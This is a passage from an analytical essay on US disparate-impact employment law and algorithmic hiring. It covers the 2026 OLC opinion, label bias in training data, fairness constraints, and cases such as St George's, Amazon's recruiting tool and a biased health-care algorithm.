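Less accurate selection also hurts people other than the employer. Suppose the employer drops its skills test for fear of a lawsuit and fills its 85 jobs by lottery. The two groups then have equal selection rates, but on average only 36 of the people hired can do the work. The other 49 can't, which hurts customers and co-workers. The lottery also turns away 49 applicants who could have done the job, about 20 of them from group B. Few employers would go that far, but any real loss of accuracy means misjudging more people, including some in the group the law is meant to protect.

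### Heriot's argument that almost everything has a disparate impact

Gail Heriot, a law professor at the University of San Diego, thinks employers have no safe criteria to use instead. Heriot (2020), in *Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Makes Almost Everything Presumptively Illegal*, argues that nearly every qualification an employer has ever used affects some group more than another. Title VII covers both sexes and every race, religion and national origin, so there are many groups to compare. In an interview with the writer Richard Hanania, *The Law that Banned Everything*, she points out that a degree requirement favours Unitarians over Baptists, and that a doughnut shop that wants experienced staff favours Cambodian Americans. She used to offer $10,000 to the favourite charity of anyone who could name a real job qualification with no disparate impact. She thought left-handedness might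 qualify, until she learned that some ethnic groups train their children out of it.

Heriot concludes that if almost everything is presumptively illegal, officials can choose whom to pursue, and employers cannot know in advance whether they are complying. She also concludes that employers protect themselves by keeping their criteria vague, which she told WORLD, a news magazine, makes actual discrimination much harder to detect. This second point favours AI, because an auditor can run a hiring model on thousands of test applications and see what changes the score, but cannot test a manager's hunch that way.

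Her examples show more about the first step of a claim than about liability. A doughnut shop rarely hires enough people to produce a disparity that chance could not explain, and an owner facing a claim could defend against it by showing that experience with doughnuts helps. The Ohio Employer Law Blog (2026) gives the same answer to the fear of quotas, arguing that the law requires employers to explain why a policy that screens out a group is necessary, not to hire more people from that group. But a small business may be unable to afford a formal study of its hiring criteria. This objection is weaker when an employer uses a trained model, because the developer has already collected the outcome records that such a study needs.

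The blog also doubts that employers would discriminate deliberately to avoid an accusation of discriminating by accident, since deliberate discrimination is illegal too. But a cautious employer may well take that risk, because uneven selection rates are easier to prove than a quiet decision to even them out. The four-fifths rule compares only selection rates, so an employer can pass it regardless of how it picks people.

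### Job testing at a retail chain

Members of racial minorities tend to score lower on standardised tests, and many people therefore assume that a firm can select better workers only by hiring fewer of them. Autor and Scarborough (2008), in *Does Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?*, tested this assumption at a national retail company whose 1,363 stores switched from informal screening to a test over about a year. An earlier version of the paper, *Will Job Testing Harm Minority Workers?* (2004), explains that the stores replaced paper applications with electronic ones during 1999 and 2000 and gave substantial weight to a computer-scored test. Managers interviewed applicants in person under both systems. Because the stores switched at different times, the researchers could separate the test's effect from company-wide changes.

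Median tenure was more than 10 percent longer among workers hired with the test. Minority applicants scored worse on the test, but it had no measurable effect on minority hiring. Productivity rose by about the same amount among minority and other workers.

Autor and Scarborough think the most likely reason is that neither the test nor the managers' earlier judgements were biased. If managers already knew roughly how applicants from each group would perform on average, the test would add no information about the groups and would only help them distinguish between individuals. They would then choose better people from each group, in about the same proportions as before. On this account, a test would reduce minority hiring if managers had previously rated minority applicants more favourably than the test did, and raise it if they had rated them less favourably.

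The study is good evidence that accuracy and inclusion need not conflict, even when groups have different average scores on a test. It is weaker evidence for letting a firm use whatever predicts best. Managers still held interviews, so the test did not rank applicants by itself. Tenure is also an outcome label, though it depends less on a supervisor's opinion than a rating does. Scarborough worked at Unicru, which sold computerised hiring systems.

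### The claim that bias rules force models to give false results

Some supporters of this view think that rules against disparate impact make AI systems dishonest. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which claims that Colorado's law "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid a differential impact on protected groups. The order instructed the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to alter "truthful outputs", and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides such laws.

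In the worked example, it is hard to say which result would be false. A capable applicant from group B scores 0.7, which is a true prediction of the supervisors' ratings but a bad estimate of the applicant's ability. Without the postcode, every capable applicant scores 0.85, which is also a true prediction. Adding 0.3 to the scores of capable applicants from group B would make those scores wrong as predictions of the ratings but right as estimates of ability.

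The order's claim fits better when the groups actually differ. If supervisors rate everyone fairly and fewer people in group B have the skill, a law that required equal average scores would require false ones. Colorado's law, which the legislature has since replaced, required companies to take reasonable care, so it probably would not have had this effect. A law can also restrict how an employer uses a prediction without changing the prediction. For example, an employer could leave every score as it is, set a pass mark and choose by lottery among those who pass.

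### The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion of June 2026

The fullest legal statement of this view comes from the Justice Department. In February 2026, EEOC chair Andrea Lucas asked the department's Office of Legal Counsel whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions are constitutional as her agency applies them. The Office replied on June 9 that they are not.

The Office starts from the principle that the Constitution guarantees equal treatment, not equal outcomes. The government therefore may not discriminate by race or push private employers to do so. The Office argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to discriminate, because nearly every job qualification has a disparate impact and the safest course for employers is to manage the racial results of their hiring. It cites *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out a promotion exam because white firefighters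 had done better on it. It also argues that the law protects majority groups as much as minorities, so almost any criterion gives someone a possible claim.

The Office does not conclude that Title VII is void, because lawyers try to read a statute in a way that keeps it constitutional. The Office finds such a reading in Justice Antonin Scalia's concurrence in *Ricci*. On this reading, an unequal result can help "smoke out" an employer who probably meant to discriminate, but it is only evidence and is not unlawful in itself.

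*Griggs* is an obstacle to this reading, because Duke Power lost even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Office answers that the company's segregated jobs and the timing of its tests pointed to at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination. Those facts suggest a motive, but Chief Justice Burger did not rely on them to infer one.

Some lawyers go further than the Office, which accepts that Congress acquiesced in *Griggs* when it amended Title VII in 1991. Morenoff argues in *Disparate-Impact Liability* (2025) that Title VII never outlawed disparate impact, since it forbids only what employers do "because of" a protected trait.

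### *Louisiana v. Callais*

The Office's main recent authority is a voting case, *Louisiana v. Callais*, which the Supreme Court decided on April 29, 2026. Louisiana had drawn a second majority-Black congressional district after a federal judge held that section 2 of the Voting Rights Act probably required one. The Court ruled six to three that the Act had not required a second one and that the new map was an unconstitutional racial gerrymander.

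Section 2 forbids voting practices that result in less opportunity for a racial group. Justice Samuel Alito wrote that it creates liability only when the circumstances support "a strong inference that intentional discrimination occurred". Plaintiffs still do not have to prove intent. Alito imagined a state whose own districting criteria would allow many maps with majority-minority districts. If the state rejected them all and could give no legitimate reason, a court could infer a racial motive without investigating what legislators were thinking.

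The Office applies the same standard to employment, but part of Alito's reasoning does not apply there. Congress passed the Voting Rights Act to enforce the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids only purposeful discrimination, and the Court held that Congress could not use that power to prohibit disparate impact alone. Congress relied mainly on its power over interstate commerce when it applied Title VII to private employers, and that power has no such limit. For private employers, the Office therefore depends on its other argument, that liability for effects forces them to make decisions based on race.

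### The three limits on a claim

The Office keeps the three steps of a disparate-impact case but changes what each side must show. An employer can establish business necessity by showing that a practice is a reasonable way to serve a valid purpose. The Office reads "necessity" to mean something like "helpful", as the Supreme Court read a similar word in the Constitution in 1819. It presumes that aptitude tests, SAT scores, background checks and high-school graduation requirements are job related. It would hold an employer liable only for a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness". The Office does not count creating a diverse workforce as a business purpose.

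This is the least convincing part of the opinion. The Office presumes that the two kinds of requirement the Court struck down in *Griggs* are lawful, which nearly reverses the burden of proof that Congress placed on employers in 1991.

The second limit is strict proof of causation. A plaintiff must identify the practice that caused the disparity and rule out outside factors and the employer's other practices as causes. Her complaint must allege facts that show this, before she can demand the employer's records. The rule protects employers from blame for differences in who applies. It could also defeat many claims about inherited disadvantage. If the court in *Griggs* had attributed the disparity to segregated schools instead of the diploma requirement, the workers would have lost at the first step.

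Finally, a plaintiff who proposes an alternative must prove that it would serve the employer's purpose "just as well", taking account of cost. If that is reasonably debatable, she loses. Because the Office focuses on intent, it reasons that an employer that refuses a fairer method with no drawbacks has probably revealed a discriminatory motive, whereas one that refuses a more expensive method may only want to save money.

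In *Callais*, the Court could demand an equally good alternative map partly because plaintiffs' experts can now find one easily by having a computer generate thousands or even millions of maps. The same standard is much harder to meet in a hiring case, where a rejected applicant usually has neither the employer's data nor its model.

### The attack on validation studies

The Office also considers the EEOC's validation rules unlawful. The Uniform Guidelines list 34 "essential" items that an employer must document if it defends a test by showing that scores correlate with job performance. They list 19 for a test that samples the work and 25 for one that measures an important characteristic. The Office quotes Heriot's judgement that a typical employer finds these requirements "incomprehensible" and cites her example of a popular handbook that takes 192 pages to explain them. It adds that an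 employer often cannot tell whether a practice has an adverse impact until it studies the results by race, so the rules bring race into decisions that had nothing to do with it.

This complaint has some merit. The agencies wrote the guidelines in 1978 for written tests and interviews, and an employer can spend a great deal on a study and still have to defend it in court. Those are reasons to write shorter rules, but the Office goes much further by presuming what a study is supposed to establish.

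The Office expresses no view on disparate-impact claims for age. It explains in a footnote that these claims do not raise the same problems, because courts do not treat age as they treat race under the Constitution. The nationwide collective in *Mobley v. Workday* concerns age, so the opinion gives Workday little help against it.

### What happens to a faulty outcome label

Under the Office's test, a capable applicant from group B in the worked example could probably show that ranking by predicted rating caused the disparity. The employer would answer that it wants workers whom supervisors rate highly. That is a rational purpose, so the employer would win the second step without saying anything about how supervisors rate people. The applicant could propose dropping the postcode, but the employer would reply that this makes the predictions less accurate and so does not work just as well.

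She can win only by proving that the ratings are wrong, and that evidence is most likely to appear in a validation study. The guidelines require employers to describe the criteria on which they collected data and how they observed, recorded and evaluated them. In a study of a hiring model, those criteria are the outcome labels. An employer that had to describe how its supervisors evaluated workers might discover that the supervisors marked down 15 of every 50 capable people in group B. The Office of Legal Counsel cites this requirement to show that the guidelines are excessive and would remove it, although it is the requirement most likely to expose the error.

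When the Justice Department announced the opinion, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said it would let businesses "hire based on performance". The employer in the example would hire based on ratings, which the presumption of job-relatedness lets it treat as equivalent to performance.

Some of the supervisors may have deliberately marked people down because of race or sex. The developer who trained the model on their ratings had no such motive, and neither did the manager who bought it, so a court that looks for intent in the decision to use the model will find none. Any intentional discrimination happened earlier, when the supervisors gave the ratings, and is now in the data. If disparate-impact law exists to detect hidden discrimination, as the Office's own theory holds, it should reach this case.

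Civil-rights groups make a broader version of this argument. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) observes that developers do not design most AI systems to discriminate, and that secrecy or complexity can make it almost impossible to discover when a system treats people differently because of their identity. A rule that requires signs of intent to discriminate would therefore not cover most of these systems, whatever their effects.

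### Whether employers have enough reason to measure well

Defenders of accurate prediction can reply that employers do not need a law to make them check their labels. A firm that mistakes good workers for bad ones loses money, and a competitor can hire the people it overlooks. The retail chain that Autor and Scarborough studied adopted a better screening method for its own reasons and kept its workers longer as a result. On this view, managers will find errors sooner than judges will, because managers know the business and lose money when they make mistakes.

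The strength of this reply depends on whether the mistake costs the employer money. In the worked example it does not, because everyone the employer hires can do the work and its supervisors' bias harms only the applicants it rejects. If the skills test were imperfect, the employer would sometimes pass over a stronger applicant from group B for a weaker one from group A, and the bias would cost it money. Even then, the employer might not notice, because it would have no recent workers from group B for comparison.

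Duke Power never studied whether its requirements picked better workers. One company's conduct around 1960 does not show how firms behave now, and developers of modern models do at least measure something. But checking a model's predictions against ratings does not show whether the ratings are accurate.

Former EEOC leaders, including Charlotte Burrows and Jenny Yang, published a rebuttal of the Office's opinion on July 1, 2026. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell's briefing *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026), they argue that the presumption of job-relatedness contradicts the text of Title VII and would encourage employers to use AI tools that nobody has validated against job requirements. They call disparate-impact law "one of the few legal guardrails" that make employers examine automated decisions. They also object that the Office identified no evidence that the law pressures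 employers into race-based decisions, and that it relied on a Scalia concurrence that no other justice joined. The Office took its description of disparate impact as an "evidentiary device" from a 2003 article by the law professor Richard Primus, which concluded that Title VII's disparate-impact standards were not unconstitutional.

The critics' argument about incentives is stronger than their argument about quotas, on which neither side has offered much evidence. Firms see the losses from bad risks they accept, but because they don't observe outcomes for rejected applicants, they never see what they lost by rejecting good ones. They therefore have good reason to correct labels that let bad risks through, and much less reason to look for labels that keep good applicants out.

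## The view that the recorded outcome is wrong and should be corrected

People who think the recorded outcome is wrong start with the labels that keep good applicants out, because firms have little reason to look for those errors. They think much of the conflict between accuracy and inclusion comes from predicting the wrong thing. They want the employer to correct the label before anyone estimates how much accuracy a fairer model would lose.

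### Barocas and Selbst on how a model acquires a disparate impact

*Big Data's Disparate Impact* (Barocas and Selbst, 2016), the best-known legal account of the problem, follows the construction of a predictive model step by step and explains how each step can harm a protected group without anyone intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015) had already summarised the argument for the EEOC.

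A developer first has to choose what the model will predict. Employers want "good" employees, so the developer must define "good" by something measurable, such as sales or length of service. Several definitions are usually defensible, and one may exclude far more members of a protected group than another.

The developer then needs labelled examples. If an employer has consistently rejected graduates of women's colleges or historically Black colleges, a model trained on its hiring decisions will learn to reject them too. If managers have undervalued disabled workers who perform as well as their colleagues, a model trained on the managers' assessments will underrate them too. The examples may also include too few people from a protected group, perhaps because the employer never recruited them.

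The inputs can do harm even when the labels are right. Employers give great weight to the reputation of an applicant's college because they can learn it for free, though it may say little about the applicant's skills. Members of some protected groups attend prestigious colleges less often, so an employer who relies on reputation will overlook a larger share of the capable applicants from those groups. Better information exists, but getting it costs money.

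Finally, an accurate input may also be a proxy. Evolv, a company that predicted which workers would soon quit, found that commuting distance was one of the best predictors. It dropped this input because American neighbourhoods are racially segregated, but other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely an input must track race before it becomes a concern, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

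### Why they expected the law to excuse the result

Barocas and Selbst divided discriminatory models into "too good" and "not good enough". A model that relies on an accurate proxy is too good because its predictions correctly reflect the uneven distribution of a trait the employer wants. An employer who shows that the trait matters for the job will probably win a discrimination case.

A model trained on biased labels is not good enough, and in principle it is easier to challenge in law, because the plaintiff can propose a corrected model as the less discriminatory alternative. In practice she may be unable to show what needs correcting. The employer has no unbiased records to compare with the biased ones, so the model will score well on the standard tests of validity. Many employers also buy their software from a vendor and cannot change it, which makes it hard to argue that they refused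 a better version. Courts could reliably reject such models only under a much stricter reading of business necessity, which the two authors thought would stop nearly all use of predictive hiring software.

They were perhaps too pessimistic about the courts. The workers in *Albemarle* defeated a study based on supervisors' rankings without having to produce better rankings. But plaintiffs have seldom built an AI case this way. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (Chien, Zink and Chen, 2025) sorts 15 American enforcement actions into two broad kinds, those alleging that an algorithm used a protected trait and those alleging that it performed badly or lacked safeguards. A model with a faulty label fits neither description well, since it may use no protected trait and predict the recorded outcomes very accurately.

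### The arithmetic of label error

Suppose that supervisors record a capable member of group *g* as good with probability 1 − *b*(*g*), so that *b*(*g*) is the share of capable people they mark down. Within each group they mark people down at random, and they never record an incapable person as good. To get a good record, someone must be capable and must also escape the supervisors' error, so the two probabilities multiply. For an applicant with inputs *x*, a model with enough data will learn:

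P(recorded as good | *x*, *g*) = (1 − *b*(*g*)) × P(capable | *x*, *g*)

In the worked example, supervisors mark down none of the capable people in group A and 15 of every 50 in group B, so *b*(A) is 0 and *b*(B) is 0.3. An applicant from group B who is certainly capable therefore scores 1 × (1 − 0.3), or 0.7. Dividing by 0.7 restores the score to 1.0, the same as that of a certainly capable applicant from group A.

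The error is hard to detect by looking at group B alone, because multiplying every score there by 0.7 still leaves stronger candidates ahead of weaker ones. It does damage only when the employer compares applicants across groups. A group A applicant with a 75 percent chance of being capable then outranks a group B applicant who is certain to be capable.

The correction works only if the employer knows *b*(B), and the ratings alone cannot supply it. Supervisors who give good ratings to 35 of every 100 people in group B could be doing so in very different circumstances:

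| Capable people per 100 in group B | Share marked down, *b*(B) | Good ratings | Correct divisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | 0 | 35 | 1.0 |
| 50 | 0.3 | 35 | 0.7 |
| 70 | 0.5 | 35 | 0.5 |

If the employer assumes that both groups have the same share of capable people, it can calculate *b*(B) from the difference in their ratings. But the parties usually disagree about whether the groups are equally capable.

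The perfect skills test in the worked example would show whether supervisors' ratings are biased, but real tests leave some doubt. If 56 percent of the group B applicants who pass a test get good ratings, perhaps 80 percent of those who pass are capable and supervisors mark down 30 percent of the capable ones. Or the ratings may be fair and the test may predict less well for group B.

An employer could estimate *b*(B) by having other judges re-rate a sample of work without knowing whose it is. If they find that supervisors marked down 15 of 50 capable people from group B, the estimate is 0.3, but with so small a sample the true rate could easily lie between about 0.17 and 0.43. When the employer hires by rank, even a tiny error can change who gets the jobs. Suppose the true rate is 0.3. If the employer estimates 0.29, capable applicants from group B score 0.986 after the correction, and all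 50 jobs still go to group A. If it estimates 0.31, they score 1.014 and get all 50 jobs, unless the employer caps scores at 1. A pass mark or a lottery among high scorers would be much less sensitive to the estimate.

The formula also holds only if supervisors make just one kind of mistake. If they rate a share *a*(*g*) of incapable people as good, the employer must estimate two error rates for each group, subtract *a*(*g*) from the score, and divide the result by 1 − *a*(*g*) − *b*(*g*).

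Dividing group B's scores also requires the employer to know who belongs to group B and to treat them differently, which raises a separate legal question. Ignacio Cofone, a law professor, thinks blocking sensitive attributes is ineffective and proposes altering the training data instead, using existing techniques to modify those attributes before training. A developer who wants to undo label error this way still has to decide how large the correction should be.

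### When a fairness constraint recovers the right answer

*Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) identifies conditions under which a developer can correct the error without estimating it. The paper studies a learner that picks the accept-or-reject rule with the fewest mistakes on its training data. It then adds a constraint called equal opportunity, which requires the rule to accept the same share of each group's members who were recorded as good.

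To see why this can help, suppose the best possible rule would accept 400 applicants, 300 from group A and 100 from group B. Eighty percent of each group really are good. Supervisors record group A correctly but mark down half the good people in group B, so only 40 of those 100 have good records.

| Decision | Mistakes against the record | Mistakes against the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Accept both groups | 120 | 80 |
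| Accept group A only | 100 | 140 |
| Reject everyone | 280 | 320 |

Without a constraint, the learner accepts only group A, because that makes the fewest mistakes against the record. Equal opportunity rules this out, since it would accept many of the people recorded as good in group A and none in group B. The learner could reject group B only by rejecting group A as well, which is far worse, so it accepts both. Doing so lowers its measured accuracy but raises its true accuracy.

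The learner can choose the best rule only if that rule satisfies the constraint on the biased data. It does here because the supervisors mark people down at random. This removes the same proportion of good records from the people the rule accepts as from those it rejects, so the rule still accepts the same share of people with good records.

Blum and Stangl proved that this works for label error as long as

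(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*e*) + *r*[(1 − *e*)(1 − 2*b*) − *e*] > 0

where *r* is group B's share of the population, *e* is the error rate of the best possible rule and *b* is the share of good people in group B whom supervisors mark down. In the example, *r* is 0.25, *e* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.5, so the left side is 0.40 and the constraint succeeds. If group B makes up no more than a quarter of the population and the best rule errs less than a third of the time, it succeeds at any value of *b* below 1. The larger group has enough accurate records to pull the decisions about the smaller one in the right direction.

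The same constraint would fix the worked example. An employer with 50 jobs would have to hire the same share of the well-rated people in each group, which means 25 from each, and nobody would need to know *b*(B).

However, the result depends on strong assumptions. The best rule must accept the same fraction of both groups and make mistakes at the same rate in both, which implies that the groups contain equal shares of good people. Suppose the rule errs 20 percent of the time and would accept 50 percent of group A but only 35 percent of group B. It accepts 80 percent of the good people in group A and 68 percent of those in group B, so it violates equal opportunity and the learner has to choose a worse rule. The two authors acknowledge that equal shares may be unrealistic in some settings, but point to offences that different groups commit at similar rates even though police arrest them at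 very different rates.

Equalized odds is a stricter constraint that also requires the learner to accept equal shares of the people recorded as bad in each group. It fails under label error because many people recorded as bad in group B are really good, and an accurate rule should accept them.

Blum and Stangl also examined a simpler correction, which gives extra weight to group B's good records until their share of the group's data matches the share in group A. This works when label error is the only problem but can fail when some records are also missing. For example, group B might have 400 people, of whom 100 are good. Two-thirds of the bad ones never enter the data, and supervisors wrongly rate half the good ones as bad. The data then contain 200 people, 50 of them recorded as good, which is the same 25 percent as in group A. A developer who compares the overall rates finds nothing to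 correct, although half the good people are mislabeled.

*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma 2023) later extended the result by dropping the special assumptions about how the data are distributed. The proof still requires that the most accurate rule on the true data already be fair, so the method can undo label error but cannot close a real gap produced by inherited disadvantage.

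### St George's Hospital Medical School

St George's, a London medical school, wrote a computer program around 1979 to choose which applicants to interview. Its developer, Dr Franglen, studied how the selection panel made its choices and adjusted the program until its scores correlated 90–95 percent with the panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all the initial screening. This account comes from *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), a British Medical Journal editorial by Stella Lowry and Gordon Macpherson.

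The application form had no question about race, so the program inferred it from surnames and places of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the program could deduct 15 points for a non-European name, and it deducted three points on average from women. Franglen told an internal review that these rules came from past admissions data and would make only a marginal difference.

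Two senior lecturers reported the program to Britain's Commission for Racial Equality in December 1986. The commission found the school guilty of race and sex discrimination. As many as 60 of the school's roughly 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so 60 would be roughly one lost interview for every eight it held.

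The program added no new bias, as the editorial stressed. It was designed to reproduce the panel's judgement, so its high correlation with that judgement partly measured how closely it copied the panel's prejudice. A developer could have raised measured accuracy further only by copying the panel more closely. To select better applicants, the school needed evidence of who would make a good doctor, which it lacked for people it had never admitted.

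The school cooperated with the inquiry, tried to contact people it might have harmed and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The commission did not issue a formal notice against it. It recommended that application forms ask about racial origin, because otherwise nobody could compare the racial makeup of admitted students with that of applicants. St George's had a better record than most London medical schools. Twelve percent of its students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster. Other schools may well have discriminated more, but their applicants were chosen by panels, so investigators had no program to examine.

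### Amazon's recruiting model

Amazon tried to learn from past applicants on a much larger scale. From 2014, a team there built software that rated job applicants from one to five stars, according to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on accounts from five people familiar with the work. The team created about 500 models for different jobs and locations and trained each to recognise some 50,000 terms from past CVs. These CVs covered ten years and came mostly from men.

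By 2015 Amazon had realised that its hiring software's ratings of applicants for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The software marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in a women's sports team, and graduates of certain women's colleges. In *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women*, an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, Goodman argues that software that looks for CVs like those in its training data is virtually guaranteed to reproduce the makeup of the existing workforce.

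That explanation depends on what the models predicted, which is unclear from the public accounts. A shortage of women in the data does not necessarily lower women's scores. If the models learned to distinguish successful applicants from unsuccessful ones, the word "women's" would count against a CV only if applicants who used it had done worse, and the remedy would be better labels. If the models learned what a typical CV looked like, the word could count against a CV just because it was rare, and the remedy would be to predict something else.

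Amazon edited the software to treat the gendered terms as neutral. But it could not rule out that the models would discriminate in other ways, and it had abandoned the tool by early 2017, according to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*. The models also favoured verbs such as "executed" and "captured", which were more common on the CVs of male engineers. Neutralising individual words leaves the label unchanged, and with 50,000 terms available, a model can usually find another proxy.

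The story is weaker evidence of harm to applicants than people often suppose. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, although Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone. The tool also often returned results almost at random, so bias may not have been the only reason Amazon dropped it.

### Replacing cost with illness

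The clearest evidence that a new label can change who gets selected comes from health care. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined commercial software that helped hospitals choose which patients with complex needs would get more attention from nurses and doctors. The software did not use race. It predicted how much each patient's care would cost, on the reasonable assumption that sicker people cost more.

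The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The software predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than care for white patients with the same number of conditions, in part because Black patients had less access to care. If the hospital had ranked patients so that equally sick people had equal chances, the share of automatically enrolled patients who were Black would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

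The costs were recorded accurately, but cost was the wrong target to predict. This has the same effect as label error, because the same level of need produced lower costs for Black patients.

The researchers then trained models on the same patients with different labels. Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group when a model predicted total cost, and 26.7 percent when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. Neither model required data on patients' race or an estimate of how far the cost figures understated Black patients' needs, so changing the label avoids both difficulties of dividing the scores.

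The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients and found the same bias. It worked with the researchers to test a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 percent. In October 2019 New York's health and financial regulators asked UnitedHealth, whose subsidiary sold the software, to show that the software did not discriminate or to stop using it.

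Employers cannot use this remedy as easily. The hospital had diagnoses for patients whether or not they entered the program, but an employer never sees how the people it rejected would have performed.

Later research suggests that an employer with a faulty label may also need to remove some inputs. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, studied models that predict arrest as a substitute for crime. Police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily, so adding neighbourhood as an input improves the prediction of arrests. If neighbourhood is only weakly related to crime itself, leaving it out can improve the prediction of crime. The postcode in the worked example is an extreme case of such an input.

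### Language models that screen applicants

An employer who asks a large language model to rate CVs may supply no outcome labels. The model's ratings then depend on the text its developer trained it on and on how people rated its earlier answers on other subjects. The employer may not know what, if anything, the resulting score predicts.

Researchers can still test such models by changing only the name on a CV. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested models that match CVs to job descriptions this way and found that they favoured names associated with white people in 85.1 percent of tests and names associated with women in only 11.1 percent. *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) had several chat models score about 361,000 CVs. The models scored women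 higher than similar men but scored Black men lower. These differences were large enough to change the chance of being hired by about one to three percentage points.

Both studies tested models that newer ones have replaced, so their figures may not describe current systems. More importantly here, one set of models put women at a disadvantage and the other gave them an advantage, so an employer could not apply a correction for one model to the next. Swapping names needs no outcome label, which makes it a good way to detect unequal treatment, but it cannot show whether the applicants with the highest scores are the best at the job. For that, the employer again needs a performance measure it has reason to trust.

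### Whether a better label exists

Such a measure may not exist. Supervisors who give ratings, customers who decide whom to buy from, and managers who give out the assignments that lead to promotion may each be biased. Even in the health-care study, a patient has a recorded diagnosis only if a doctor has made one, so people with less access to care can look healthier than they are. The researchers partly addressed this problem by checking laboratory results and blood pressure, which also showed that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score.

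Employers can similarly compare blind-marked work samples, error rates and ratings from several supervisors, which all have faults but not necessarily the same ones. If a model selects much the same people whichever measure it uses as its label, label error is less likely to explain the disparity. If the choice of label changes the result substantially, the employer has reason to investigate before relying on any of them. This reply is weaker where every available measure shares a bias, as when a hostile workplace makes some people perform worse. Barocas and Selbst note that even fair assessments will then produce biased data. They suggest that the employer also change the workplace, with better training or more family-friendly conditions.

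Choosing a new label also requires a judgement. A hospital has to decide whether extra care should go to the patients with the most illnesses, the most dangerous illnesses or the most to gain from it. An employer that replaces ratings with sales figures has decided that sales matter more than whatever else supervisors noticed. Defenders of relabelling reply that choosing the old label required a judgement too, because sending care to the costliest patients was a choice about whom to help, even if the people who made it thought of it as a technical detail.

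That reply shows that the old label deserves no special protection, but not that the new one is better. A developer could try a dozen labels, keep whichever gave the racial balance the employer wanted, and call the result a correction. Heriot and the Office of Legal Counsel would see this as managing racial results, which they object to. An employer can meet much of that objection by choosing the label based on evidence about the work, before seeing its effect on each group. The skills test in the worked example passes this check, since an employer would prefer it to the supervisors' ratings even if every applicant came from group A.

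## The view that developers should search for an equally accurate model with less disparate impact

Even when an employer trusts its label, a developer can train many different models to predict it. People who hold this view think another model would usually predict about as well and exclude fewer people from the protected group, so a firm rarely has to give up much accuracy to reduce a disparity. They conclude that the firm should have to look for that model.

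### Many models with the same accuracy

A model's accuracy rate measures how often it is wrong, but not which people it is wrong about. Two models can therefore be equally accurate but select different people, which computer scientists call model multiplicity. Suppose a lender has 100 applicants from each of two groups, and 50 in each group would repay a loan.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
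| Approved from group A | 60 (46 repay, 14 default) | 52 (41 repay, 11 default) |
| Approved from group B | 40 (34 repay, 6 default) | 48 (39 repay, 9 default) |
| Defaults | 20 | 20 |
| Sound borrowers refused | 20 | 20 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Group B's selection rate as a share of group A's | 67% | 92% |

Both models approve 100 loans and make 40 mistakes, so a lender who looks only at these totals has no reason to prefer either. But Model 1 fails the four-fifths rule, and Model 2 passes it easily. Group B in effect faces a higher standard under Model 1, since 15 percent of approved applicants from group B default, compared with 23 percent from group A.

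Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024), in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, trace multiplicity, the existence of different but equally accurate models, to the many small choices developers make, such as which inputs to use, which records to train on and how many passes to make through them. Each choice can change who gets selected without much effect on accuracy. Unlimited data would yield a single best model, but firms train on limited data. Models used for hiring and lending also make many mistakes, which a different model could distribute differently. Black and colleagues conclude that when a model has a disparate impact, a less discriminatory one of equal accuracy "almost always" exists.

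That conclusion is more secure for small datasets and inaccurate models than for large datasets and accurate ones. Forty mistakes could be distributed among 200 people in many ways, but a developer may not be able to train a model to produce each of them. The practical evidence is encouraging but limited. One research team that Black and colleagues cite varied a single stage in building a criminal-risk model and found alternatives with accuracy within 1 percent of the original and a racial disparity in selection rates more than 10 percent lower.

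### The argument for a duty to search

Black and colleagues want the law to require employers, lenders and landlords to search for an equally accurate model with less disparate impact before they use one that has a disparate impact. Developers focus on their chosen measure of performance, so they are unlikely to find a fairer model by chance. But they already train and compare many candidate models, so they would only have to measure disparity as well as accuracy. A rejected applicant usually cannot do this, so if the law required her to find the alternative, her success would depend mainly on how much money she has.

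The legal argument goes back to *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court described Congress's aim as the removal of "artificial, arbitrary, and unnecessary barriers" to employment. If an equally accurate model would exclude fewer people, the additional exclusions are unnecessary. A firm that never looked for such a model has a weak claim that the one it used was a business necessity.

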